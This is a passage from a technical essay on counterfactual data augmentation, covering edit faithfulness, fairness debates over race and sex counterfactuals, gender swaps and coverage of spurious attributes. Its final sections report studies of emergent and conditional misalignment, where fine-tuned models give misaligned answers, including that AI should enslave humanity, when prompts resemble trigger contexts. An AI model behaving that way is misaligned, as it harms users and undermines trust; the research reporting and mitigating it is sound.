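| Rewriting in the style of a matched review that differs in mentioning food | 0.84 | 0.75 |

Naive rewriting was worse than no augmentation. A randomly chosen review differs from the original in its opinions as well as its style, and GPT-4 may have copied both. The last method added 2,537 rewritten reviews, while the other two rewriting methods added 1,000 and 926, so some of its five-point gain over ordinary matching may come from the larger number of edits.

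The clinical experiments used the difference-in-differences procedure. Models trained on notes from one Boston hospital had to identify medical conditions in notes from other institutions. Augmentation raised precision, the share of the model's findings that were correct, by more than 7 percentage points, and recall, the share of true conditions it found, by more than 8. On a harder transfer, detecting demographic details left in anonymised notes, augmentation raised the combined score for precision and recall from 66.9 to 71.9, compared with 70.0 for reweighting and 66.5 for naive rewriting. Naive rewriting had the best score at the original hospital, so a developer who tested only there would have chosen the method that scored lowest on the transfer.

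These results support the use of matched edits, but they are only indirect evidence that the edits are faithful, since no one knows what the other caregivers would have written. In the earlier simulation, Feder, Wald and colleagues knew the true counterfactuals and corrupted them on purpose. A correct edit moved the spurious part of each data point all the way to its new value, while the worst edits moved it about 20% of the way. With 600 examples and a strong correlation, training on even the worst edits gave better accuracy than the alternatives. With more data, reweighting was more accurate, because its errors shrink as the sample grows, while the errors from bad edits remain. The simulated edits all moved in the right direction, so the test does not cover the earlier case of an editor who changes the tone to suit the rating.

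### Replaying a language model's random choices

When a language model wrote the original text, its random choices can serve as the background factors U. A model gives each possible next word a score, then chooses one at random, favouring high scores. An equivalent procedure, the Gumbel-max trick, adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to each score and picks the word with the highest total. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (2024) infers random numbers that would have produced the observed text, changes the model and regenerates the text with the same numbers.

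An invented example shows how this preserves an author's choices:

| Next word | Score for horror | Random number | Total | Score for romance | Total with the same number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| clumsy | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| scary | 2.0 | 0.2 | 2.2 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| sweet | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 | 2.1 |

"Sweet" is the most typical word for a romance, but this text used "clumsy" for the horror film, and its counterfactual would use "clumsy" for the romance too. With such counterfactuals, the paper found that common techniques for changing a model's behaviour through its internal workings have considerable side effects on the text.

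*Gumbel Machine* (McNichols, Scarlatos and colleagues, 2026) extends the idea to human writing. It uses a language model as a stand-in for a student, infers random numbers that would have led the model to produce the student's summary or essay, and replays them with an instruction to write a version that deserves a different score. On summaries by school pupils, the intended score and an automated marker's score agreed at 0.67, compared with 0.18 when a model was asked for a minimal edit (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The new versions were also more similar to the originals. Some of the improvement in agreement comes from extra training on marked work, which the minimal-edit method did not have.

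We can't learn from either measure what the student would have written. The inferred numbers describe how the student's words differ from what the model predicted, but not the reasons, such as haste or a small vocabulary. Even for text by a language model, sampling procedures with identical word probabilities can lead to different counterfactuals, and we can't determine from the text alone which procedure is right.

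### Traces of the rewriting program

Language models tend to make unrequested changes when they edit text. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, wanted to measure how much an attribute affects a reward model's score. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite film reviews to start, or not start, with a vowel. GPT-4o also corrected the spelling, and in one review it changed the writer's girlfriend to an ex-girlfriend. Such side effects distort the measurement.

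Their solution is to rewrite each text twice, changing the attribute and then changing it back, and to compare the two rewrites. One original review started with a vowel, was full of typing errors and got a reward of −7.6. The first rewrite started with a consonant, had no errors and got −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by 2 points. The second rewrite started with a vowel again, still had no errors and also got −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimated effect of zero.

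Two assumptions make the method accurate on average. The side effects must have the same distribution whichever way the program changes the attribute, and the reward must be a sum,

reward = a(Z, features that rewriting leaves alone) + b(features that rewriting may alter).

Comparing an original text with one rewrite gives the effect of Z plus the difference in b between the original and the rewrite. When both texts are rewrites, that difference averages to zero. But if GPT-4o made texts longer when adding an attribute and shorter when removing it, the estimate would still include the effect of length.

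Reber and colleagues tested the method by adding increasing numbers of typos to the reviews that began with a vowel. The estimate from double rewriting stayed near zero, as it should, while the estimates from single rewriting and from comparing unedited reviews became increasingly wrong. When they applied the method to leading reward models, the measured effect of length was much smaller than a simple comparison of long and short answers suggests.

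RATE measures a model rather than training one. Training on two rewrites of each text would remove clues like the curly quotation marks in the earlier example, because every text would carry the program's traces. But errors that cancel in an average would remain in the individual pairs, so a classifier trained on the altered review would still learn about an ex-girlfriend.

The quality of the generator can matter more than which features it changes. In *On Counterfactual Data Augmentation Under Confounding*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) define confounding between two features as twice their mutual information, which is zero only when the features are independent. They prove that setting the core features, the spurious attributes or both without regard to their usual causes removes the confounding. They then used several kinds of generator to make images with new core features, such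 as a different digit in the same colours. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on test images without the spurious correlations.

| Training data | Coloured digits | Digits with coloured backgrounds | Textured digits | Hair colour in photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 69.8% | 50.1% | 41.8% | 91.2% |
| Reweighted images | 75.4% | 57.4% | 45.5% | 92.6% |
| Augmented, adversarial network | 61.3% | 41.0% | 17.5% | 90.8% |
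| Augmented, variational autoencoder | 69.3% | 51.6% | 31.9% | 91.3% |
| Augmented, diffusion model | 80.3% | 73.8% | 62.7% | 94.7% |

All three generators made the same change according to the causal graph. The diffusion model, the strongest of them, gave the best results on every task, while the adversarial network made the classifier worse than it was without augmentation.

The generators needed images without the spurious correlation to learn how to make the change, and Reddy and colleagues trained them on the few such images in the training set. If every 1 in the data is green, a generator cannot learn to separate the digit from its colour. Language models are trained on far more varied data, so the problem is less severe for them. But if most of the horror reviews in that data are harsh, a model may soften the verdict when it turns a horror review into a romance review.

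### Measuring how faithful the edits are

Measuring the error directly requires texts whose causes are known. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) built three such datasets in *LIBERTy*: interviews with nurses, posts about symptoms and job applicants' personal statements. An explicit causal model generates the facts for each text, such as a patient's symptoms. GPT-4o then writes the text from those facts, an invented persona and a template, with random sampling turned off. To produce the counterfactual, they change one fact, update any facts that depend on it, and have GPT-4o write the text again with the same persona and template. This carries out Pearl's three steps exactly, because they know all the equations and background factors.

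They then tested how well other methods could predict the effect of each change on five classifiers. One method used a language model to edit the original text. Another, matching, instead used an existing text that had the desired value and was otherwise similar to the original. An error of 0 is perfect, and the ordering score is the share of comparisons in which the method correctly identified which of two changes had the greater effect.

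| Method | Error | Ordering score |
|---|---|---|
| Edits by a language model | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| Best matching method | 0.34 | 0.74 |

An ordering score of 0.49 is about what guessing would give. On the posts about symptoms, where the task is anti-causal, the edits did even worse, with an error of 0.67 and a score of 0.36.

Earlier research had found the opposite on CEBaB, where edits by language models were better than matching. Toker and colleagues explain that people wrote CEBaB's reference texts by editing the originals. Both people and language models tend to make small edits, so the earlier test measured how well a model imitates a human editor. This explanation is plausible, and it means that agreement with human editors is weak evidence of faithfulness. But their own test may favour matching, because GPT-4o wrote both the matched texts and the reference texts from the same templates,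 giving them a shared style that an edited text may lack. Toker and colleagues also measured effects on predictions and did not train classifiers on the edits.

Even a perfect edit must express the new value of Z in particular words, and a model may react to the wording. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the language model DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they paraphrased a sentence without changing the gender, it changed its answer on 14.1%. The rates are statistically indistinguishable, so most of the apparent sensitivity to gender may be sensitivity to any change of wording. Feldman, Venugopal and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments*, find that simple estimates of an attribute's effect are badly biased because a text mixes the attribute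 with its other content.

This affects how developers should test a model after augmentation. If the model still changes its answer on 10% of edited pairs, the cause could be sensitivity to the attribute or general instability, and only a comparison with paraphrases that change the text by a similar amount can show which. Yang and colleagues made this comparison for an earlier study of medical advice, which had reported that models were sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests remained statistically significant. But the comparison still showed a clear gender bias when the task was to predict people's occupations from short biographies.

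## Whether a person's race or sex can be changed with all else held equal

An editor can turn a man's biography into a woman's by changing a few words, but it is much harder to say what the biography would have contained if the same person had been a woman, because sex can affect people's schooling, their jobs and how others describe them. Race raises the same problem. Courts still ask such questions. Anthis and Veitch (2023), in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*, cite *Bostock v. Clayton County*, a 2020 case in which the US Supreme Court asked whether an employee's sex was a "but-for" cause of the employer's decision.

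### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, call a prediction counterfactually fair if it would have been the same had the person belonged to a different demographic group. Let Z be a protected attribute such as race or sex, X the other recorded facts about the person, and U the background factors. For a person with X = x and Z = z, the predictor f must satisfy

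P(f_{Z←z}(U) = y | X = x, Z = z) = P(f_{Z←z′}(U) = y | X = x, Z = z)

for every prediction y and every other value z′. The subscript Z←z′ means that we set Z to z′ by intervention and let everything that depends on Z change with it. Both sides describe the same person, so computing them takes Pearl's three steps of abduction, action and prediction. Anthis and Veitch use the simpler form f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)), which is counterfactual invariance with a protected attribute as Z.

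Suppose a law school's entrance test score is X = U + 10Z, where U is how well prepared the applicant is and Z is 1 for men and 0 for women. U has the same distribution in both sexes, but men score ten points higher at equal preparation, perhaps because schools coach boys more for this kind of test. A woman who scores 70 has U = 70 and would have scored 80 as a man. The table compares two ways of predicting her performance.

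| Predictor | Actual prediction | Recorded sex flipped, score unchanged | Full counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| X, which ignores sex | 70 | 70 | 80 |
| X − 10Z, which corrects men's scores | 70 | 60 | 70 |

The predictor that ignores sex passes a test that flips only the recorded sex, even though it is not counterfactually fair, while the predictor that corrects men's scores fails the test despite being counterfactually fair.

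Augmentation with flipped records can therefore do harm. If later performance equals U, half the applicants are women, and preparation is spread evenly over a wide range, a model trained accurately on the original records learns X − 10Z. Suppose we then add a copy of each record with the sex flipped and the score and label unchanged. Recorded sex no longer helps predict performance. A score of 70 comes equally often from a woman with U = 70 and a man with U = 60, so the best prediction is 65. A woman and a man who both have U = 70 were each predicted to score 70 on performance before, but now get predictions of 65 and 75. A faithful edit would have changed the score along with the sex, and the model would have kept its correction.

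Kusner and colleagues make a similar point with car insurance. In their example, aggressive drivers tend to prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who are no more aggressive than anyone else. An insurer that sets prices by colour alone overcharges that race. In a linear model, an insurer that uses both colour and race can separate the two reasons for buying a red car, which makes its predictions counterfactually fair.

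Kusner and colleagues also tried the idea on a survey of 21,790 US law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and entrance test scores. They believed that race and sex had affected all these measures, so they could not use any of them directly. One of their models inferred a hidden variable called "knowledge". Another subtracted from each score the part that race and sex predicted and used the remainder. Both were slightly less accurate, with typical errors of 0.929 and 0.918, compared with 0.894 for a model that omitted race and sex and 0.873 for one that used everything. But to test fairness, they simulated the counterfactual students from their own causal model, so the fairness results depend on that model being correct. They acknowledge that even experiments generally can't falsify equations of this kind.

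Race and sex may also affect the first-year grades used as the label, which would violate the irrelevance assumption. Kusner and colleagues respond by aiming to predict only the part of the outcome that the protected attributes do not affect. Ricardo Silva, one of the four authors, later illustrated a drawback of this approach. In *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (Silva, 2024), he describes a business owner whose customers are prejudiced against his ethnic group. Their prejudice raises his risk of defaulting on a loan, and a lender that disregards this may leave him in debt. A better predictor would not help him, because it would not change his customers' behaviour. Silva suggests that public funds or tax incentives could share the risk.

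### Whether race and sex are separate from their effects

When we write X = U + 10Z, we assume that we can change a person's sex while holding the rest of the person fixed. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, argues that this assumption misunderstands what such categories are. She takes the constructivist view of race, on which slavery, colonisation, segregation and other historical practices created the racial categories now in use. If we imagine switching the race of an otherwise identical person, she argues, we reduce race to its signs, such as skin colour. She also regards discrimination as a "thick" ethical concept, one that both describes and judges an act. On that view, measuring a causal effect cannot establish discrimination without a moral theory of what is fair.

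Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct the argument at causal models in particular. It has four steps:

1. A causal model is modular, which means that we can change one of its mechanisms and leave the others as they were.
2. Some of the facts that these models treat as effects of sex are part of what sex is as a social status.
3. Changing those facts changes the category itself.
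4. So no intervention can change sex alone, or change one of its supposed effects while sex keeps its meaning.

They explain the second step with religion. Sunday Mass and the authority of the pope are part of what makes Catholicism the religion it is, not effects of it in the way that a broken window is the effect of a stone. In a modular diagram, one could replace Mass with Saturday services at a synagogue for all Catholics, and "Catholic" would supposedly keep its meaning and its other effects.

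Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply their argument to graduate admissions at Berkeley in the 1970s, a standard example in work on causation. The university accepted 44% of male applicants and 35% of female applicants, but the gap disappeared within departments because women applied more often to the competitive ones. Pearl separates the direct effect of sex on admission from its indirect effect through choice of department. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that the two effects cannot be separated, because the association of mathematics with men is part of the social meaning of sex. Such associations are also part of the reason we care about sex discrimination. An admissions officer who rejected people with attached earlobes would be irrational and unkind, but this would not be discrimination in the same serious sense, since nothing else in society depends on earlobes.

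The second step is plausible, and the last is the most open to challenge. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that an individual Catholic may reject the pope, because their claim concerns the category in society as a whole. But augmentation needs a counterfactual about one person in an otherwise unchanged society. If one applicant had been a man, people would still associate mathematics with men. Their argument is therefore a strong objection to asking what Berkeley would have done if men and women had chosen mathematics equally often, but a weaker one to asking how a screening program would treat one altered application. They say they care about individual cases only as evidence about general categories, which is reasonable in social science, but a developer may care about the individual case itself.

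Kasirzadeh and Smart (2021), in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning*, ask what would make a counterfactual about race true, such as "If Nora had not been Latina, she would not have been denied admission." To judge it, we need an account of what being Latina consists of and a rule for deciding which imagined worlds are similar enough to ours to count. They consider three accounts of race. Sceptics deny that races exist, so there is nothing to vary. The constructivists they discuss define race partly by relations of power, for the purpose of fighting injustice, and Kasirzadeh and Smart doubt that race can be varied apart from that purpose. That leaves a biological account, which they reject as scientifically outdated.

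It is fair to ask for a stated account, though few developers who swap names or pronouns give one. The elimination of constructivism is less convincing, because a status that society confers can still affect how one person is treated. Silva calls a related argument an "old favorite zombie". No single intervention controls all the components of race, but some of those components could still be causes. In the 2017 paper, he and his co-authors had described an intervention on race as shorthand for many narrower interventions, each of which might be possible separately.

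The shorthand leaves open which of the specific changes to make. Anthis and Veitch imagine Bob, a Black defendant whom a court's risk-assessment program rates as high-risk. In the counterfactual where Bob is White, his parents may or may not also be White, and he may or may not have grown up in the same neighbourhood. They don't try to settle this, but the answer can determine which predictor is fair. In the test example, suppose four of the ten points come from examiners who mark men more generously and six from the coaching boys receive. The same woman would have scored 74 if the examiners had taken her for a man, and 80 if she had also grown up as a boy.

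| Predictor | Actual prediction | Examiners took her for a man | She also grew up as a boy |
|---|---|---|---|
| X − 4Z | 70 | 70 | 76 |
| X − 10Z | 70 | 64 | 70 |

Each predictor is fair under one reading and unfair under the other. Path-specific fairness makes the choice explicit. As an essay in Phenomenal World (2019) describes it, the developer measures the effect of race along each path in a causal diagram and keeps only the effects along paths that someone has judged fair. A law school might decide that coaching produces real skill and correct only for the marking. This is better than leaving the choice unstated, but the school has to know that the marking is worth four points and the coaching six. The method also assumes that the paths can be separated, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny.

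### What a name swap measures

Another reply is to change how others perceive a person's race or sex instead of changing the trait itself. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, propose studying the effects of perceived traits instead of actual ones. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements, some of which a researcher can manipulate. One design they recommend exposes people to a racial cue and measures the response. The other uses variation within a racial group to measure the effect of a single element.

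In the best-known experiment with a racial cue, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan (2004) sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names that sounded Black or White. The names affected how often employers called back. Weinberger (2023), in *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination*, explains why this tests for race discrimination rather than name discrimination. An ordinary intervention cuts a variable off from its causes, and employers could infer nothing about race from a name that had no connection to it. The experimenters instead used what Weinberger calls signal manipulation, changing the name to one the applicant would plausibly have had if they were of another race.

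Weinberger compares it with testing whether buyers pay more for authentic paintings. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original, but a dealer can list an original as a forgery and see what people offer. The price depends on social conventions, yet authenticity is more than the label. He argues that race can likewise be a social construct without being identical to the signals by which people recognise it. This seems to me the most useful reply for augmentation, because a developer who edits text is always editing signals.

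A name swap is a good test of whether an employer or a model responds to the signal in the name. But it leaves the rest of the application unchanged, so it can't detect whether the application already carries the effects of race, such as qualifications reduced by earlier discrimination. In the test example, this corresponds to flipping the recorded sex and keeping the score.

Besides race, a name suggests class and age, because names differ in popularity between social classes and go in and out of fashion. Suppose a screening model estimates the probability that an applicant is Black and the probability that they are working class, then deducts 2 points times the first and 3 points times the second. Its estimates for two names might be as follows.

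| | Probability of being Black | Probability of being working class | Average deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Name B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 1.1 |

Swapping the names changes the score by 2.5 points, 1.6 from race and 0.9 from class. If both names suggested the same class, the difference would be 1.6. If the names indicated race less clearly, it would be smaller still, even though the model would be just as biased. Bertrand and Mullainathan used birth certificates and a survey to choose the names for their study. According to Weinberger, they left out Maurice and Jerome because respondents did not reliably identify them as Black names.

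Matching names on class assumes that class is separate from race. If the model infers class *from* race, a developer who adds a wealthy address to both applications leaves part of the model's racial bias out of the comparison. Kohler-Hausmann argues more generally that signs of race affect how people interpret everything else about a person, so two résumés that differ only in the name may seem different to the reader in every other respect. In *What is perceived when race is perceived and why it matters*, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) extend the criticism to studies of perceived race, arguing that these still need a theory of race and a theory of fairness. Weinberger accepts some of this, granting that counterfactual tests can't determine which categories deserve protection, but he maintains that they are hard to do without once a society has decided.

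### The dispute over demographic parity

Demographic parity, the marginal independence test described earlier, requires only ordinary data, but counterfactual fairness also requires a causal model. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* that the causal model adds little.

A counterfactually fair predictor provably satisfies demographic parity if the background factors, U, are independent of the protected attribute. This is because a fair prediction depends on U in the same way for everyone, and U has the same distribution in every group. Silva points out that the result does not hold for every causal model. Counterfactual fairness lets a predictor use facts that race does not affect, such as where a person's parents lived before the person was born, and these may still differ between groups.

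The reverse claim is more contentious. Rosenblatt and Witter take any predictor that satisfies demographic parity, call its output U, and define a new predictor that returns U. The new predictor is counterfactually fair in a causal model where the protected attribute Z does not affect U. Silva objects that renaming the output does not make it unaffected by race in the real world.

In a simplified version of his counterexample, a woman's test score X(0) and the score X(1) she would have had as a man are both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the predictor returns the observed score. Predictions have the same distribution in both sexes, so demographic parity holds. If a woman scored 1 and the correlation ρ between the two scores is 1, she would also have scored 1 as a man, and the prediction is fair. If ρ is 0.5, her score as a man would have had a mean of 0.5 and a standard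 deviation of 0.87. If ρ is 0, her score as a man would have been independent of her actual score. The data look the same in all three cases because nobody takes the test as both a woman and a man.

In the earlier example, X = U + 10Z, the same U determines both scores, so ρ is 1. Subtracting each group's average then achieves both kinds of fairness. Silva argues that this result depends on the equation, which no data could confirm.

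The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness for a fixed causal model. Their theorem applies when the developer can choose the model. Read that way, it is a useful warning to auditors that a developer who chooses the causal model after seeing the predictor can certify the predictor as counterfactually fair whenever it satisfies demographic parity.

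Anthis and Veitch show that the matching group test depends on how Z and Y came to be associated.

| Source of the association | Example | Test equivalent to counterfactual fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Race affects whether police detect a crime, but not whether someone commits it | Demographic parity |
| Selection on the label | Illness and wealth both affect whether a patient has a laboratory test | Equalised odds, the conditional test described earlier |
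| Selection on predictors | A bank has repayment data only for the customers who chose it, and race and finances affect that choice | Calibration: equal rates of the outcome among people with the same prediction |

These equivalences require that the association be purely spurious, that Z and the other variables have no common cause, and that no two effects of Z cancel exactly. The last assumption is natural for a predictor already in use but doubtful for one trained to pass the test, because a penalty for failing demographic parity rewards any way of equalising the groups, including raising some people's predictions and lowering others'. Effects cancel in this way in Fawkes and Evans's example of reviewers with opposite habits of sentence length.

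Even a correct causal model may lead to poor decisions. In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan and colleagues (2022) found that enforcing causal definitions of fairness in college admissions can produce a class that is less prepared and less diverse than other policies would. For example, suppose 1,000 people, 200 of them from a minority group, apply for 100 places, and race affects every available measure of preparation. If the college can't use anything affected by race, it has to hold a lottery, which admits 20 minority applicants on average. If it instead admitted the 25 best-prepared minority applicants and the 75 best-prepared others, the class would be more diverse and better prepared. Nilforoshan and colleagues suggest making diversity an explicit aim of the policy.

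### Gender swaps in training text

The name "counterfactual data augmentation" comes from work on gender swapping. In *Gender Bias in Neural Natural Language Processing* (2018), Lu, Mardziel and colleagues studied models that associated occupations with one gender, for example when working out whom a pronoun refers to. They added a copy of the training text with words such as "he" and "she" swapped, which reduced the bias and preserved accuracy.

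Swapping words from a list works badly in languages where other words must agree in gender with the swapped word. In Spanish, making "el ingeniero alemán" (the German engineer) female requires changing all three words, to "la ingeniera alemana". *Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Mitigating Gender Stereotypes in Languages with Rich Morphology* (Zmigrod, Mielke and colleagues, 2019) presents a model that makes these changes together. The model produced the right word forms 90% of the time in Spanish and 87% in Hebrew. Across four languages, training on its output reduced gender stereotyping by a factor of 2.5 on average.

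*It's All in the Name* (Hall Maudslay, Gonen and colleagues, 2019) added first names to the words being swapped. It studied word embeddings, which represent each word as a list of numbers based on the contexts it appears in. Earlier methods had weakened the direct link between, say, "nurse" and "she", but stereotyped words still clustered by gender. Adding names to the swap reduced a measure of this clustering by 49%. This suggests that a model can recover gender from signals that a short list of swaps leaves in place.

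Many such signals also remain after the names are changed. Swapping the pronoun in "She captained the netball team at a girls' school and later trained as a nurse" gives "He captained the netball team at a girls' school and later trained as a nurse." The pronoun no longer predicts the occupation, but netball, a proxy for gender, still does if it is more common in nurses' biographies than in engineers'. An editor could also change netball to rugby and the girls' school to a boys' school, but this would add the editor's beliefs about gender to the text. Assuming that this particular person would have played rugby relies on a generalisation about men, which may be the very stereotype the training was meant to weaken.

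How much this matters depends on the purpose. When a model has to work out whom "she" refers to, the grammar and meaning of the sentence usually settle the answer, and swapping the pronoun removes a misleading cue. A company that wants its screening model to disregard an applicant's stated sex can also use swaps, although the model may still respond to a mention of netball. Swaps are the wrong method if the company wants to correct for unequal opportunities, as the test-score example showed, or if a question calls for difference awareness, like the earlier one about prostate screening.

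Researchers are still developing gender swaps for language models, as in *Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (2026). Others use reinforcement learning on pairs of prompts that differ in a demographic detail. Tests of both kinds of model need the same comparison with paraphrases that Yang and colleagues made on medical questions.

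## Whether the pairs cover every spurious attribute and value

Edited pairs break only the correlations they vary. If an editor turns horror reviews into romance reviews and changes nothing else, training gives the classifier no reason to ignore a review's length or the website it came from. The coverage assumption, that the pairs vary every spurious attribute over all its values in deployment, can fail in three ways:

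- A missing value: the pairs switch films between horror and romance, but the classifier later has to rate reviews of documentaries.
- A missing attribute: the pairs never vary the website, although one site's reviewers are unusually harsh.
- A missing combination: the pairs vary genre only in short reviews, so the classifier may still rely on genre in long ones.

Gupta and colleagues found an example of a missing combination in consistency training, where training on cues at the start of a prompt gave little protection against cues at the end. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) discusses a related gap in label-flipping edits, which is that editors leave many core features unedited.

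Missing values are the easiest gap to fill, since the developer already knows the attribute and does not need to pair every value with every other. If a classifier gives the same output to the horror and romance versions of a review, and to the romance and documentary versions, it must also give the same output to the horror and documentary versions. With 50 genres, 49 pairs per review can therefore impose the same constraint as all 1,225 possible pairs.

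The arrangement of those 49 pairs matters when training is imperfect. If swapping one genre for the other in each training pair still changes the output on 1% of reviews, then outputs for the genres at the two ends could differ on up to 49% of reviews when the pairs form a chain, but outputs for any two genres can differ on at most 2% when every other genre is paired with romance.

### What pairs can identify

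A missing attribute is a deeper problem, and a theorem about learning from unlabelled pairs explains why. von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, studied models that learn to represent two versions of an input in the same way, such as two crops of one photograph. They write the input as X = g(C, S), where C is the content, which editing leaves alone, and S is the style, which editing may change. The theorem has five main assumptions:

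1. The content is identical in both versions.
2. Each edit changes a randomly chosen subset of the style variables and leaves the others as they were.
3. The function g is smooth and has a smooth inverse, so the input determines C and S exactly.
4. C and S are continuous, and almost every combination of them has positive probability density. They may still be correlated, and content may even influence style.
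5. Every style variable has some chance of changing, and its new values can fall anywhere in a small region around the old one.

Now train a smooth function f, with as many outputs as there are content variables and each output between 0 and 1, to minimise

E‖f(X) − f(X̃)‖² − H(f(X)),

where X̃ is the edited version and H is entropy, which is greatest when the outputs spread evenly over their range. With unlimited data, the result is f(X) = h(C) for some invertible function h. The representation then contains all the information about content and none about style, a property that von Kügelgen and colleagues call block-identifiability. It does not separate the content variables from one another.

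The proof uses the fact that some function of C makes the first term zero and maximises the entropy. Any other minimiser must do equally well, so it must give both versions of every input the same output. It therefore cannot depend on a style variable, because some edits would change that variable and hence the output. The entropy term rules out constant outputs and forces the function to use all of the content.

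This argument fails if the edits never change a style variable, because the pairs then can't be used to distinguish that variable from content. The choice of edits therefore determines which variables count as content and which as style, whatever the developer intended.

A three-variable example shows the problem. Let V be the reviewer's verdict, G how frightening the film is, and L the length of the review. Suppose the model is f = aV + bG + dL. We want it to depend only on V. Each change in the table is an increase or decrease of 1, with equal probability.

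| What changes within the pairs | Average squared difference in output | Weights that make it zero |
|---|---|---|
| G in every pair, L never | b² | b = 0, with any a and d |
| G in 90% of pairs, L in the other 10% | 0.9b² + 0.1d² | b = d = 0 |
| G and L in every pair, always by the same amount | (b + d)² | d = −b, with any a |

In the first row, a model that measures only length satisfies the pairs as well as one that measures only the verdict. The labels don't distinguish the two models if length predicts the rating in the training data. In the second row, a few edits to length are enough in principle to rule out the length-only model. The third row shows that varying both attributes may not be enough, since G − L never changes. The fifth assumption excludes this case, which could arise in practice if a rewriting program always lengthened a review when it made the film sound more frightening.

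The theorem also assumes unlimited data and uses continuous variables, which only roughly describe text. In a linear model, each pair supplies one equation, so 100 pairs can rule out at most 100 independent directions in a representation that may have thousands. *GRIT* (2025) studies which invariances a finite, noisy set of pairs can enforce and when those are enough for robustness.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues tested the idea on computer-generated images of objects. With random crops alone, the learned representation encoded the background's colour well but the type of object poorly. When they also distorted the colours, it encoded the type of object almost perfectly.

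Backgrounds raise the same difficulty in real photographs, as in Makar and colleagues' experiment with flipped and rotated birds. In *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning*, Yadav, Sharma and Yadav (2026) varied the background itself, using an image generator to put each object in several new settings. They trained a model to represent those versions alike, then trained it further with an objective that gives most weight to the group with the highest error. On photographs of water birds and land birds, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was 92.5%, against 70.8% for ordinary training. But the group objective alone reached 91.6% without generated images. The evidence for new backgrounds is stronger on MetaShift, another image benchmark, where the figures were 81.7% and 67.1%.

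### Misalignment that returns in context

A missing combination can hide dangerous behaviour in a language model. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models to write insecure code and found that they also behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code. This spread from a narrow task to general behaviour is called emergent misalignment. According to Nature Asia's summary, the fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to a set of unrelated questions about 20% of the time, versus 0% for the original model. Some answers said that AI should enslave humanity.

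Mixing harmless examples into the training data seems to prevent the bad behaviour, but Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that it can return when a prompt resembles the fine-tuning data. They trained GPT-4o on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. On the standard questions, fewer than 0.4% of answers were misaligned, even when 90% of the training examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt told the model to format its answer as a Python string, 22.3% of answers were misaligned, even when only 20% of the training examples were insecure code.

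The cue can also be a topic. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were poisonous fish recipes and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The model gave no misaligned answers when a user was bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip.

Training on harmless conversations *after* the insecure code worked better. With 10,000 of them, misalignment under the Python prompt fell to about 0.4%, still ten times the rate without the prompt.

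Some triggers are hard to anticipate. Dubiński and colleagues also studied inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training to make the unwanted behaviour seem expected. In one experiment, the training data gave the model a Hitler persona, and the added instruction told it to adopt an unexpected character when role-playing. The trained model almost never claimed to be Hitler when given no such instruction, but in some training runs it often did when told *never* to adopt unexpected characters. A developer listing likely triggers would probably not think to include the opposite of the training instruction.

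### Supplying the missing combination

*ContextLift* (Mai and Kaczér, 2026) treats conditional misalignment as a spurious correlation and uses counterfactual augmentation to break it. Z is the situation a user describes, X* is the request, and the label is whether the training answer is good or bad. The table shows the kinds of example involved when the fine-tuning set contains bad security advice.

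| Source of the example | Situation | Request | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning set | Security | Security advice | Bad |
| Generic safety data | None | General | Good |
| ContextLift copies | Security | General | Good |

With only the first two kinds, a model can predict bad answers from either the situation or the request. Mai and Kaczér argue that the model uses the situation because that is the simpler feature. Generic safety data can't correct this because it never combines a security situation with a good answer.

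ContextLift creates the missing examples without a language model or any labels. A text-matching rule extracts the opening sentences of a fine-tuning prompt, stopping at the first request, which is identified by a question mark or a phrase such as "how do I". The extracted context is kept if it is 6 to 60 words long. The method then adds this context to a copy of a generic safety example and leaves the answer unchanged. One copy combines a user's worry about security alerts on a laptop with a question about a *Frozen* character's Instagram account. The context goes before the request in 70% of copies and after it in the rest.

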